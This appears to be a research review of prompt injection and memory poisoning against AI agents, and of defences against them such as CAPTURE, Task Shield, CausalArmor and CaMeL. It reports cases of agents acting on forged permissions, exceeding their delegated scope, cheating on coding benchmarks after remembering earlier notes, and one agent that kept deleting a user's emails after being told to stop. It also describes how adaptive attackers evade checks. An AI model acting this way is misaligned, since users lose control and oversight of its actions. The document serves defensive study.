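| CAPTURE | 7.0% | 10.0% | 17.5% |

Suppose a user pastes part of a contractor's document into the chat to ask about it, and the passage includes a false claim about her preferences. The claim is now labeled as coming from her channel. The filter checks which channel delivered the text, not who wrote it. In the earlier authorship calculation, this means setting $q$, the probability that she is the author, to 1 for everything in the chat. The summary buttons that Microsoft found exploit the same mistake.

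CAPTURE also checks whether the claim fits the user's history, which helps when the channel label is misleading. But pasted text accounted for 50.7% of the attacks that still succeeded against it. Another 21% came from attackers who repeatedly asserted a small shift over many turns, which looks similar to a gradual change of mind. Chat software could mark pasted text as someone else's words until the user endorses it, although people also paste their own writing.

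An attacker who can test reworded claims on a private copy of CAPTURE can remove its security advantage over the provenance filter. When Hossain and colleagues simulated such an attacker, using the system's released weights, successful poisoning of CAPTURE rose from 11.5% to 24.7%, while the rate for the filter rose only from 20.0% to 22.1%. The 95% interval for the difference under this attack runs from 1.9 points in CAPTURE's favour to 7.2 in the filter's, so the experiment doesn't reliably show which system is safer. CAPTURE's remaining advantage is that it follows more genuine updates.

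Attackers without the weights succeeded less often. Twelve outside testers, who knew little more than that the target was a personalised memory system, wrote 240 attacks. These succeeded 18.3% of the time against CAPTURE, 26.3% against the filter and 50.4% against recency-based memory. A company that builds on published weights should probably plan for the 24.7% success rate of attackers who have the weights.

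### From simulated users to real ones

Language models wrote the benchmark's conversations, and the program that generated them also supplied the labels that trained the gate. CAPTURE could therefore have learned patterns specific to the generator. Hossain and colleagues reduced this risk by using a different family of models to write the test conversations. They also had people label 720 events independently, and the program's labels matched the human labels 83.6% of the time. They still treat the results as comparisons between methods, not estimates of how often attacks would succeed in real use.

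They then recruited 40 people, who each held four to six sessions over two to three weeks with an assistant that kept no memory of them. After each session, the software extracted the participant's preferences, and the participant labelled each one as genuine, temporary, specific to one context, or incorrect. The researchers replayed these histories to every system and added six attacks per person, which the participants never saw.

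The attacks succeeded 12% of the time against CAPTURE, 15% against the filter and 43% against recency-based memory. The 95% intervals for the first two overlap heavily (7% to 18% and 9% to 22%). CAPTURE led more clearly in usefulness. Its responses won 67.5% of comparisons with a model that had no memory, while the filter's won 58.5%.

The replay favored CAPTURE because participants' stored labels supplied the answers to the gate's questions, so the system never received a wrong answer. In practice, a busy user might approve a false preference without reading it. The researchers also wrote the attacks themselves. On HorizonBench, an independent benchmark of changing preferences, CAPTURE was better than recency-based memory at resolving contradictions (0.72 against 0.58) but no better at revising beliefs (0.78 against 0.79). HorizonBench contains no attacks, so no test combined real histories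 with attacks written by outsiders.

### How far one false entry reaches

CAPTURE's tests cover short conversations about preferences, while MemoryDojo, by Yang and colleagues, follows a false entry through a longer series of tasks. MemoryDojo contains 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. The attacker adds text to only one tool result. The agent then continues with ordinary tasks, writing to memory after each session and reading from it before the next.

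Insertion measures whether any recognisable part of the planted text entered memory, even if reworded. Retrieval is the share of later sessions in which the agent retrieved some of that text. Behavioural reach is the share of sequences in which the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once in a later session. Task-level reach is the share of all later tasks in which it did so. If an attack worked on one task in each of four sequences, out of ten sequences with ten later tasks each, behavioural reach would be 40% and task-level reach 4%.

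The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, on sequences that stayed within one kind of work. For the last two columns, another language model refined the planted text for each memory system.

| Memory system | Insertion | Retrieval | Task-level reach | Behavioural reach | Task-level reach, refined | Behavioural reach, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
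| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

Four of the five systems stored nearly everything, so they differed mostly in what happened after storage. Graphiti kept the original text but usually returned short facts about how people and things were related, and these often omitted the false claim. In these results, task-level reach equals the retrieval rate multiplied by how often the agent acted on what it retrieved. For Letta, refining the text raised the retrieval rate only from 65% to 72%, but the agent acted on what it retrieved 64% of the time, up from 24%. A defence that only makes false entries harder to find would not have addressed most of the resulting increase in reach.

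False entries also multiply when an agent acts on one and then records what it did, because the record becomes a second entry supporting the first. With the refined text, 63% of the A-MEM sessions that retrieved any of the planted material included such a copy. Deleting the original entry would therefore often leave the false information in memory. The copies also look like independent confirmation, although they all come from one email.

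Filling memory with about 50 earlier, harmless conversations weakened the attacks, because more entries competed for retrieval. With this longer history, task-level reach in mixed sequences of tasks ranged from 0% for Letta to 5.3% for Memora. But Memora's agent did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45% of sequences, so an attack with a low success rate per task can still harm many users.

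Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, report a higher success rate for a narrower test. They sent false information by email and calendar invitation to five memory agents running on four models, in 16 scenarios. The agents saved the false information to memory in about 98% of attempts. When the user later made the kind of request the attacker had prepared for, the agent acted on the false memory about 60% of the time. Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including many unrelated to the planted text, so the two rates don't conflict.

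ExpeL had the lowest rates in this test, from 28% to 63% depending on the model. This agent treats its memories as examples of past work instead of established facts. How an agent uses a memory can therefore limit the damage even after the false entry is stored.

Most of the false information did not look like an attack. Torres and colleagues asked a GPT model to find prompt injections, and it detected 85% of the messages that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. A specially trained detector caught no messages of either kind.

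They then tried screening each item before the agent saved it. One version of their screen calculated a vulnerability score,

$$V = t \times (1-o),$$

where $t$ is high for instructions and zero for facts, and $o$ measures how well the source is known. Under this formula, a false fact gets a score of zero even if a stranger wrote it. The screen can still reject the fact as useless, but an attacker's false facts usually look useful. In tests on two of the models, this version admitted about 70% or more of the false memories.

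A stricter version used a seven-point checklist that covered potential harm, the source and contradictions with other memories. It cut admissions to an average of 15% on three of the models but still let in 77% on Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest. Adding a second check at retrieval brought overall attack success below 12% on the three stronger models and to 20% on Llama, with little harm to the agents' ordinary work. However, the attackers did not know about the defence, and CAPTURE's results show that such knowledge can make a large difference.

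### False beliefs without an attacker

An agent can also form false beliefs about its user from things she really said. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had simulated users give agents small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother asking, and the agent wrote a note about this for future sessions. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a high-stakes task, where checking first would have revealed a problem.

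When they had no memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in fewer than 1% of cases. With their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. In one simulated case, a note from a routine deletion led Sonnet to send about $1.2 million in payments to an unverified account in all ten runs, which it never did without the note.

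The user's words were strong evidence about the to-do file but almost none about the payments. Someone who wants to approve every large payment might say the same thing about a to-do file, so the likelihood ratio for payments is close to 1. The agent wrongly applied evidence about one decision to another.

Liang and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Let $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which the original conversation justifies a preference, and $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ those that the note covers. The agent overgeneralises while writing if

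$$\mathrm{sc}(m) \setminus \mathrm{sc}(H) \neq \emptyset,$$

meaning that the note covers situations the conversation did not. It can also overgeneralise while reading, by applying a narrow note too widely. Of 599 notes, a judging model rated 93% as broader than the user's instruction. But replacing the note with a full transcript, which preserves the original context, still led Sonnet and Opus to act unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases. Agents with notes that looked fairly narrow also acted unsafely almost as often as those with the broadest ones, so reading the notes is a poor way to find out whether they are safe.

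The same thing happened with other kinds of preference. With notes from a user's request for kindness during a painful time, Sonnet 4.6 preferred her weaker poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. After users complained about uncritical feedback, Opus 4.7 found flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Notes from legitimate repairs to outdated software tests raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on a coding benchmark from 29% to 74%.

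The strongest model tested, Claude Fable 5, was much less affected in some settings. With notes, it skipped a necessary confirmation in about 5% of cases, and its cheating rate barely changed. But it reported flaws in more than half of the sound arguments after users had asked for rigour. Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to expose this failure, and the software loaded every note automatically, so the figures don't show how often the failure occurs in ordinary use.

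When an agent ignores its user's wishes, investigators therefore can't assume that an attacker was involved. A provenance filter would accept every one of these notes, because the user did say the words behind them. CAPTURE's fields for scope and duration address errors in writing the notes, but nobody has tested CAPTURE on these tasks. For errors in reading them, Liang and colleagues suggest that the agent treat remembered preferences as evidence when the stakes are high, and that the software ask the user before a remembered preference permits an irreversible action.

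## Do checks of actions against the user's intent work?

A designer can check what an agent is about to do even after false evidence has reached its context or memory. The check compares each proposed action with an estimate of what the user wants, and blocks the action if the two don't match. How well this protects the user depends mainly on where the estimate comes from and whether an attacker can also write to that source.

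### How AgentDojo scores attacks and defences

Most tests of these checks use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, Slack, travel and banking software. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combined 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. In a banking case, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill while an attacker uses planted text to try to make the agent send them money. The benchmark now has over 900 such combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

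AgentDojo reports the attack success rate and the share of tasks the agent completes with and without an attack. A low attack success rate means little without the other two figures. In *CausalArmor* (2026), Kim, Parmar and colleagues found that PiGuard, a trained classifier that screens incoming text, cut the attack success rate on Claude 4 Sonnet from 2.3% to 0.6%. But the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 84.0% to 31.3%.

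Simple programs do the scoring by checking the final state of the software, such as whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. The same worry applies to any defence that uses a language model as its checker.

### Comparing each step with the request

Task Shield, which Jia, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Task Shield*, asks whether each step serves the user's stated goals. In the contract-email example, Task Shield would handle the sender's false claim of permission as follows:

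1. A language model lists the instructions in the user's message. Here there is one, to summarise her contract emails.
2. The same model lists every instruction in the agent's plans, its proposed tool calls and the text that its tools return. Its prompt tells it to include implicit instructions, so it might turn the sender's claim into "send a reply".
3. It gives each of these instructions $e$ a score $s(e,t)$ from 0 to 1 for how much it contributes to each user instruction $t$. Task Shield rejects $e$ only if the total is zero:

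$$S(e) = \sum_{t} s(e,t) = 0.$$

4. It warns the agent about rejected instructions, reminds it of the user's goals, and blocks any rejected tool call.

Sending a reply doesn't help produce a summary, so it should score zero. But if the user had asked the agent to "deal with" her contract emails, a reply would clearly contribute, and Task Shield would allow it no matter who suggested it. The threshold is also lenient. If the model gives a confirmation a score of 0.1 because it might help slightly, Task Shield allows it.

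With GPT-4o as both agent and checker, Task Shield cut the success rate of AgentDojo's strongest standard attack from 47.69% to 2.07%, or about 13 of the 629 cases. The share of tasks completed under attack rose from 50.08% to 69.79%. These are early results on a model from 2024, and Jia and colleagues tried three attacks, all fixed templates not adapted to the defence.

They also tested parts of the system separately, using GPT-4o-mini on the Slack tasks. Checking only incoming text from tools lowered attack success from 57.1% to 4.8%, while checking only the agent's outgoing tool calls lowered it to 7.6%. Doing both lowered it to below 1%, but the agent then completed 50.5% of tasks under attack, compared with 63.8% with only the incoming check. An incoming check can stop a false instruction before the agent plans around it, which may be why the agent completed more tasks with that check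 alone.

### Finding the text behind an action

A checker can also look for the text that led the agent to act, instead of judging what the user wants. It allows the action if that text is in the user's message.

*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces IntentGuard, which is designed for models that write out their reasoning before answering. The "intent" in its name is the model's own, meaning the instructions it plans to follow. IntentGuard makes the model list these instructions at the start of its reasoning and again at the end, then compares each one with passages of the context, looking for shared words. If an instruction matches a passage from an untrusted source, IntentGuard either asks the user to confirm the instruction or hides the passage and runs the model again.

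In the contract emails, the agent should list the summary, which matches the user's message. If it also lists a reply and the wording matches the sender's email, IntentGuard will catch it. The outcome is less clear if the agent treats the sender's sentence as a fact and decides for itself that replying is part of the job. The reply may then match no passage or not appear on the list. Kang and colleagues planted instructions in their tests, so their results don't settle this.

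They did check how well the lists matched the instructions carried out. Under attack, Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, carried out 19.3% of the instructions in the test after listing them and another 10.9% without listing them. More than a third of the instructions it carried out were missing from its lists. These figures cover the user's instructions as well as the attacker's, so they don't measure how often attacks were missed.

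CausalArmor relies on what the agent does when text is missing, so it needs no honest account from the model. Before a sensitive action such as sending or paying, it removes the user's request and each untrusted passage from the context in turn, and measures how much less likely the action becomes. For an action $Y$, a context $C$ and a part $X$ of that context, the influence of $X$ is

$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X).$$

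Suppose the agent has a 50% probability of sending the reply when it has its full context, 5% if the sender's email is removed, and 40% if the user's request is removed instead. The email's influence is $\ln(0.50/0.05) \approx 2.3$ and the request's is $\ln(0.50/0.40) \approx 0.2$. At the default setting, CausalArmor flags any passage with more influence than the request, so it flags the email. A language model then rewrites the email, the software blanks out the reasoning the agent has written since reading it, and the agent chooses again.

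Blanking out the agent's reasoning matters because an agent that has accepted a false claim may repeat it from its reasoning after the original claim is removed. Without this step, average attack success rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

CausalArmor's rewriting step may not remove a false claim that the user gave permission. Kim and colleagues told the rewriting model to delete instructions and keep facts relevant to the user's request, and "the user has agreed to replies" looks like a relevant fact. CausalArmor then carries out the agent's new choice without checking it again.

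Removing one passage at a time can also miss influence that several passages share. If two emails report the same agreement, removing either one leaves the other in place, so the probability of a reply may hardly change and neither email seems influential. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could in theory spread influence this way, but argue that real attacks usually depend on one decisive passage. They suggest testing groups of passages together.

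### Fixing the plan before reading

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Florian Tramèr and others proposed in 2025, estimates the user's intent from their request before the agent reads anything else. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it divides the work between two language models. A planning model sees only the request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. A second model reads the outside text but cannot use any tools.

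For the contract emails, the program would fetch them, have the second model summarise them and show the user the result. The sender's claim reaches only the second model. The program has no step that sends email, and nothing in the inbox can add one. The software that runs the program also records where each value came from, and can block a tool call that breaks a rule, such as one that would send private data to someone not allowed to read it.

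The false claim can still appear in the summary and mislead the user. Kang and colleagues make a similar point about planted misinformation and phishing links, which don't require any change to the agent's plan.

The guarantee is also narrower if the task contains a condition. If the user asks the agent to confirm receipt of finalised contracts, as in the earlier test case, the program has a branch that sends a confirmation if the second model classifies a contract as final. Outside text cannot add a branch, but it can affect which one the program takes. So a sender can get a confirmation by falsely calling a draft final, even when CaMeL works as designed.

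*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all injections in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the protection weakens when one agent hands work to another. They had a coordinating agent fetch job applicants' details from a database through a second agent, then tell a third to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. All three ran CaMeL. A sentence planted in the database did not change the first two agents' plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its message to the third agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's words and also emailed the data to an outsider.

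This is the same authorship error, made when one agent briefs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of agents with an untrusted tool has this weakness, even if each agent is secure alone. Their remedy is to send trusted instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The channels made the agents less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

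### Attack success and task completion together

The table compares three of the checks on AgentDojo. The attacks on Task Shield and CausalArmor used the benchmark's standard template, while the attacks on IntentGuard came from a model that revised its text in response to the defence. All figures are percentages.

| Check and agent's model | Attack success, no check | Attack success, with check | Completed under attack, no check | Completed under attack, with check |
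|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield, GPT-4o | 47.7 | 2.1 | 50.1 | 69.8 |
| IntentGuard, Qwen3-32B | 72.3 | 9.2 | 46.4 | 68.7 |
| CausalArmor, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5 | 0.6 | 32.5 | 50.9 |
| CausalArmor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.3 | 0.0 | 84.0 | 83.7 |
| CausalArmor, Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1 | 0.1 | 90.4 | 87.1 |

On the weaker models, the checks raised task completion as well as security, partly because AgentDojo does not count a task as completed if the attack also had an effect.

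The old attack rarely worked on the stronger models even without checks, so the drawback of checking is clearer there. With no attack present, CausalArmor lowered Claude 4 Sonnet's completion rate from 89.4% to 82.5% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 92.8% to 86.6%. A company that expected only this attack would lose about seven completed tasks in a hundred on Claude 4 Sonnet to prevent an attack that succeeded about twice in a hundred tries.

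But newer models may have learned to recognise the standard template during training. When Kim and colleagues had a language model write new templates, one of them raised attack success on unprotected Claude 4 Sonnet to 19.0%. CausalArmor reduced that to 0.5%, a much larger benefit for the same drawbacks.

Checks also take time. CausalArmor made ordinary tasks take 22% to 30% longer on these three models. In tests reported in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), Task Shield roughly tripled the running time because it calls a language model for each message.

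### Attackers who adapt, and newer models

Fourteen of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues surveyed used automated search to find effective attack text. Researchers still test defences mostly against hand-written templates, and Wang and colleagues think this makes the defences seem more secure than they are.

Kang and colleagues gave their attackers full knowledge of IntentGuard, including the model's weights. The 9.2% success rate in the table is the worst result for Qwen3-32B on AgentDojo. In a web browsing test, the rate was similar, falling from 100% without the defence to 8.5% with it. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who can send many emails needs only one to work. Both models they tested were also fairly small.

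Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor against a different kind of adaptive attacker in DoomArena, a benchmark in which an attacking model reads the conversation and rewrites a shop's product database as the conversation proceeds. With CausalArmor, attack success on Gemini 3 Pro fell from 88.9% to 3.7%, while task completion without an attack fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. The attacker adapted to the conversation but not to CausalArmor's measurements. Kim and colleagues advise companies to keep secret which smaller model computes the influence scores, since an attacker who knew could test attacks against it beforehand. They could not run CaMeL on this benchmark because a plan fixed at the start would miss details the user supplies in later turns.

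Models released in 2026 still need some kind of protection. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 40 computing tasks such as repairing and deploying software. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average when a language model judged the records, and 15.4% when fixed programs did the scoring. Under the language model's scoring, rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. On a subset of cases where attacks worked especially often, defensive instructions in the prompt cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while with classifiers built for chat safety it was still about 44%. These results provide little evidence about checks of intent in particular, but they suggest that the 2% to 5% rates for AgentDojo's standard attack are a poor guide to current risk.

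### When the checker reads the same email

Jia and colleagues' Task Shield judges each step using the whole conversation, for good reason. If a user asks the agent to complete her to-do list, the checker can't tell that paying the electricity bill serves her request until it has seen the list. But this also exposes the checker to any forged permission in the conversation.

Suppose an agent accepts a forged permission half the time. If a checker accepts it 10% of the time and its errors are independent of the agent's, the forgery gets past both in 5% of cases. If a different checker accepts it in 80% of the cases where the agent does, the forgery gets past both in 40% of cases. This checker stops only a fifth of the attacks that fool the agent, even though it might score very well on other kinds of attack.

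Jia and colleagues used the same model as agent and checker, which makes it more likely that both will make the same mistakes. Using a different model as the checker would help only partly, because Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refined emails often worked on other companies' models too. Their paired emails are also closer to an attack on the agent's model of user intent than AgentDojo's standard attack is.

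A designer can instead keep outside text away from the checker. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a second model that receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed tool call and a short record of earlier steps. This model checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the action serves one of the user's goals, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user specified. If any check fails, it explains the problem and the agent gets one more try.

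Models often recognise bad input when asked about it but act on it anyway. AgentVisor was a response to this gap, which Robinson and colleagues also found. Across the tests, AgentVisor reduced attack success to 0.65% and lowered task completion by 1.45% on average. The attacks were all hand-written templates, so an adaptive attacker might do much better.

The separation is also incomplete. The record of earlier steps includes a brief summary of what each tool returned, and a program must read the email to write it. If the summary includes the false claim that the user has authorised replies, the checker receives that claim in a form that looks more official. The agent's second attempt also goes ahead without another check.

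If a designer closed both gaps, the checker would see only the request. The sender's claim could not mislead it, but the checker would also miss a true message that an honest colleague passed on from the user.

CausalArmor lets the agent use outside text, provided the user's request has more influence on its decision. This helps against planted instructions unrelated to the task, but not in the case of the travel-refund agent. Its user has told it to pay approved claims, so every payment depends on both her instruction and a note of approval. CausalArmor measures how much the note affected the decision, but the user needs to know whether it should have. A perfect forgery has the same influence as a real note, so CausalArmor must pass both or flag both.

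### Steps that depend on what the agent reads

Wang and colleagues call a task context-dependent if the user has authorised the agent to decide its next step from what it finds. They judged that 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed could not handle such tasks. They argue that many of these defences score well on benchmarks because they suppress outside text and rarely lose points for it. In most benchmark tasks, the user's request already determines what the agent should do.

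They built AgentPI to test the other kind. Its tasks require the agent to choose a tool, fill in a value, follow an if-then condition, do a calculation or obey instructions in a document the user told it to follow. The attacker falsifies the information each step depends on. They ran eight defences, including Task Shield, on GPT-4o-mini.

Some defences nearly eliminated attacks that made the agent call a forbidden tool. But no defence was reliable when the attacker corrupted a value, a condition or a calculation, because the resulting action looked like one the user had asked for. Progent, which enforces rules about what each tool may do, let the fewest forbidden-tool attacks succeed, but with it the agent completed fewer than 30% of tasks when there was no attack. The agent also ran faster with Progent than with no defence, because so much of the work was refused early on. The tests used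 GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the exact rates will have changed. However, even a better model cannot tell from a payment instruction alone that the account number in it is false.

A defender can reply that most jobs people give an agent are narrow and rarely need outside text to change the plan. CaMeL's results support this. If it completes a comparable share of AgentDojo's tasks, a model can write the whole plan in advance for many ordinary errands in email, banking and travel, and use outside text only to fill in the details. Stronger models also plan better, which fits the shrinking performance loss that Peters-Gill and colleagues observed.

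The reply is weaker for work like the travel-refund agent's. It also depends on AgentDojo's tasks being typical of what people delegate, which Wang and colleagues dispute.

When a task tells the agent to follow a document's instructions, Kang and colleagues argue that the only secure way to proceed is for the user to mark the document as trusted, or to confirm the instruction when IntentGuard raises an alert. In one such banking task from AgentDojo, the user tells the agent to read a file of notices from her landlord and follow the instructions precisely. The genuine notice raises her rent by 100, so the agent should change her regular payment. Kim and colleagues describe a case in which an attacker had added a demand for a money transfer to the same file. CausalArmor removed the demand and kept the notice, and the agent went on to look up her regular payments. If the user had marked the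 whole file as trusted, she would have authorised the transfer along with the rent increase.

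## Can any rule separate genuine evidence from forged evidence, and when should the agent ask?

The forged demand in the landlord's file had nothing to do with the rent, so a program could tell it apart from the genuine notice. A false notice raising the rent by 150 instead of 100 would have looked just like a real one. Two mathematical results show that there are limits to what any rule can achieve when forgeries resemble genuine evidence.

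### When the evidence is identical

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian divide an agent's information into verified evidence, such as a sender's confirmed identity, and unverified information, such as most of what an email says. Together these form an observation $o$, which includes the agent's memory and the result of every check it has run. A policy gives each observation a probability $\pi(o)$ that the agent will act.

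Take the earlier example of the colleague who emails the agent to confirm receipt of the contracts, as the user asked him to before her flight. Now suppose instead that she asked for nothing, and an attacker who has taken over the colleague's account sends the same email. If every check gives the same result, the agent has the same observation in both cases and must send the confirmation with the same probability. If that probability is 30%, the attack succeeds 30% of the time and the genuine request fails 70% of the time. In general,

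$$\underbrace{\pi(o)}_{\text{acts on the forgery}} \;+\; \underbrace{1-\pi(o)}_{\text{blocks the genuine request}} \;=\; 1.$$

At least one of the two error rates is therefore 50% or more. An agent that always makes the same decision on the same evidence is wrong every time in one of the two situations. A more intelligent model faces the same limit unless it can find a difference between the situations.

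Some policies are still better than others, because genuine and forged requests are rarely equally common or equally costly to get wrong. Take the earlier 100 refund requests, of which 95 were genuine and 5 forged, with a loss of 1 for a wrongful refusal and 9 for a wrongful payment. An agent that pays each request with probability $p$ has an expected loss of

$$95(1-p) + 9 \times 5p = 95 - 50p,$$

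so it does best to pay them all. If more than 10% of the requests were forged, it would do best to refuse them all.

### When the evidence partly differs

Most forgeries differ from genuine evidence in some way. Hossain and colleagues, who built the CAPTURE memory system, proved a limit for these cases. In their setting, an agent must accept or reject a claim that contradicts a stored preference, using only the time since evidence last confirmed that preference and the channel that delivered the new claim.

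Call each combination of these facts $x$. Let $P_g(x)$ be how often it occurs among genuine changes and $P_a(x)$ how often it occurs among the attacker's forgeries. The total variation distance measures how much the two patterns differ:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \big|P_g(x) - P_a(x)\big|.$$

It is 0 when the patterns are the same and 1 when they never overlap. The attacker can reduce it by choosing when and where to plant his claims. Let $D$ be the smallest distance he can achieve. If $F$ is the share of forgeries the rule accepts and $R$ the share of genuine changes it rejects, then against that attacker

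$$F + R \;\ge\; 1 - D.$$

To see why, let $d(x)$ be the probability that the rule accepts a claim with facts $x$. Then $F = \sum_x P_a(x)\,d(x)$ and $R = 1 - \sum_x P_g(x)\,d(x)$, so

$$F + R = 1 - \sum_x \big(P_g(x) - P_a(x)\big)\,d(x).$$

The rule minimizes this total by accepting a claim only when its facts are more common among genuine changes than among forged ones. The sum on the right then equals the total variation distance, which is the largest value any rule can give it.

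With $D = 0.3$, the two error rates must add up to at least 70%, so an agent that rejects only 10% of genuine changes has to accept at least 60% of forgeries. Suppose half of all genuine changes arrive through the user's chat and half through summaries and shared files, while 20% of forgeries reach the chat in pasted text. Then $D = 0.3$, and an agent that trusts only the chat accepts 20% of forgeries and rejects 50% of genuine changes, which add up to the minimum of 70%.

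Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's result matches the case where the distance $D$ is 0 because a genuine request and a forgery produce identical evidence. The error rates must then add up to at least 1. The same proof works for any kind of evidence, so $x$ can stand for everything the agent has observed.

Hossain and colleagues also measured the distance for the attacks in their benchmark. They made 480 pairs, each matching a genuine change with a forgery on the same topic and at the same point in a conversation. The distance was about 0.335, so the error rates of any rule using age and channel had to add up to at least 66.5%. The provenance filter, which trusts only the user's channel, accepted 20.8% of the forgeries and rejected 45.6% of the genuine changes, for a total of 66.4%, about at the limit. Because the distance is an estimate, a better rule using the same two facts might exist, but it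 would probably have lowered the total by less than four percentage points.

### What neither result proves

Neither proof shows how often a forgery is this hard to tell from genuine evidence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian start with two situations that look identical, and they say that such a pair may not exist in a given deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can check, what the attacker controls and which norm applies. They argue informally that such pairs will become more common for fully autonomous agents, because an attacker can invent endless contexts and each check covers only some claims. This is plausible, but they have no count of real cases.

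The distance of 0.335 comes from the attacks in one simulated benchmark, and a different attacker might make it smaller. A defender may also do worse than the limit, because the best rule depends on how the attacker behaves and the defender usually has to choose a rule first. The limit applies only to rules that use just age and channel, so a designer can avoid it by giving the agent other evidence as well.

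### More history

Hossain and colleagues proved that adding information never makes a given attacker's forgeries harder to distinguish from genuine changes. The added information helps if it sometimes reverses the verdict based on a claim's age and channel alone. For example, two claims can be equally old and come through the same channel, but only one may repeat a pattern the user has shown before.

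To test how much the full history helps, the researchers trained a separate neural network to read it. On held-out pairs, the network's accuracy averaged 83.5% across genuine changes and forgeries. Its error rates on the two therefore add up to about 33%, half the provenance filter's total. The attackers in this test had not adapted to the network, and adaptive attackers more than doubled their success against CAPTURE.

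History also helps an agent judge what its user has delegated. In one delegation scenario by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, the agent may produce standard reports for a colleague in accounting, who eventually asks it to approve an expense.

A history of legitimate requests cut such out-of-scope actions from 29.9% to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 36.2% to 24.5% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 Pro improved least, from 32.2% to 24.2%. All three models still carried out over 90% of legitimate requests, so they had not simply become reluctant to act.

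A Bayesian agent could learn the boundary in the same way. Suppose it has six tools and is unsure whether a colleague may request all of them or only two. If she picks at random from the tools she is allowed, five requests that use only those two are $3^5 = 243$ times more probable if she is limited to them than if she may request all six. The ratio is much smaller if she would have needed only those two tools anyway.

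The scoring of some scenarios is debatable. In one, the user says the agent may "make or update tasks" for a colleague, and the researchers count changing a task's priority as out of scope, though many people would call that an update. The error rates are therefore less certain than the differences between conditions. The benefit also depends on the history being genuine, and an attacker who can write to the agent's memory can forge the history too.

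### Limits the user states

A user can also tell the agent what it must not do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this in 100 scenarios where nobody is trying to deceive the agent. In each, an email from a colleague contains two requests, only one of them authorised. In a legal example, a paralegal asks the agent to update the status of a case, which it may do, and to tell an outside lawyer that the company accepts a contract clause, which it may not.

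When the user had described only what was allowed, the agent sent the unauthorised message in 65 of the 100 scenarios with GPT-5.2, 34 with GPT-5.4 and six with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When she added that such outside communication needed her approval, the numbers fell to 12, zero and zero. Zero in 100 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

One sentence helped a great deal, but it named exactly the kind of action under test. A user can't list every unwanted action in advance, and overly broad limits will block useful work. According to The Decoder, OpenAI advises users to give agents explicit instructions instead of telling them to review their emails and take whatever action is needed.

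Giving the model an instruction also does not guarantee that it will comply. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Software outside the model can enforce a rule more reliably, if the user sets a firm one.

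In Yan's experiment, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model approved some actions automatically and referred the rest to the user. A third group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

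The people who wrote rules blocked 39.6% of the excessive actions, while those who decided every action blocked 59.6% and those with the automatic reviewer blocked 53.9%. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 81.4% of their rules, and when the assistant asked about an excessive action, they approved it 66.8% of the time. It is unclear why they approved more than the other groups.

Some of these approvals may reflect what people really wanted. For example, all 31 rule-writers who were asked about phoning the airport to confirm a flight said yes. The categories were also broad, so a "never" rule for spending would have stopped both a $25 lounge pass that the user hadn't requested and the airport ride that she had requested. A firm rule works best for a category where the user never wants the agent to act on its own.

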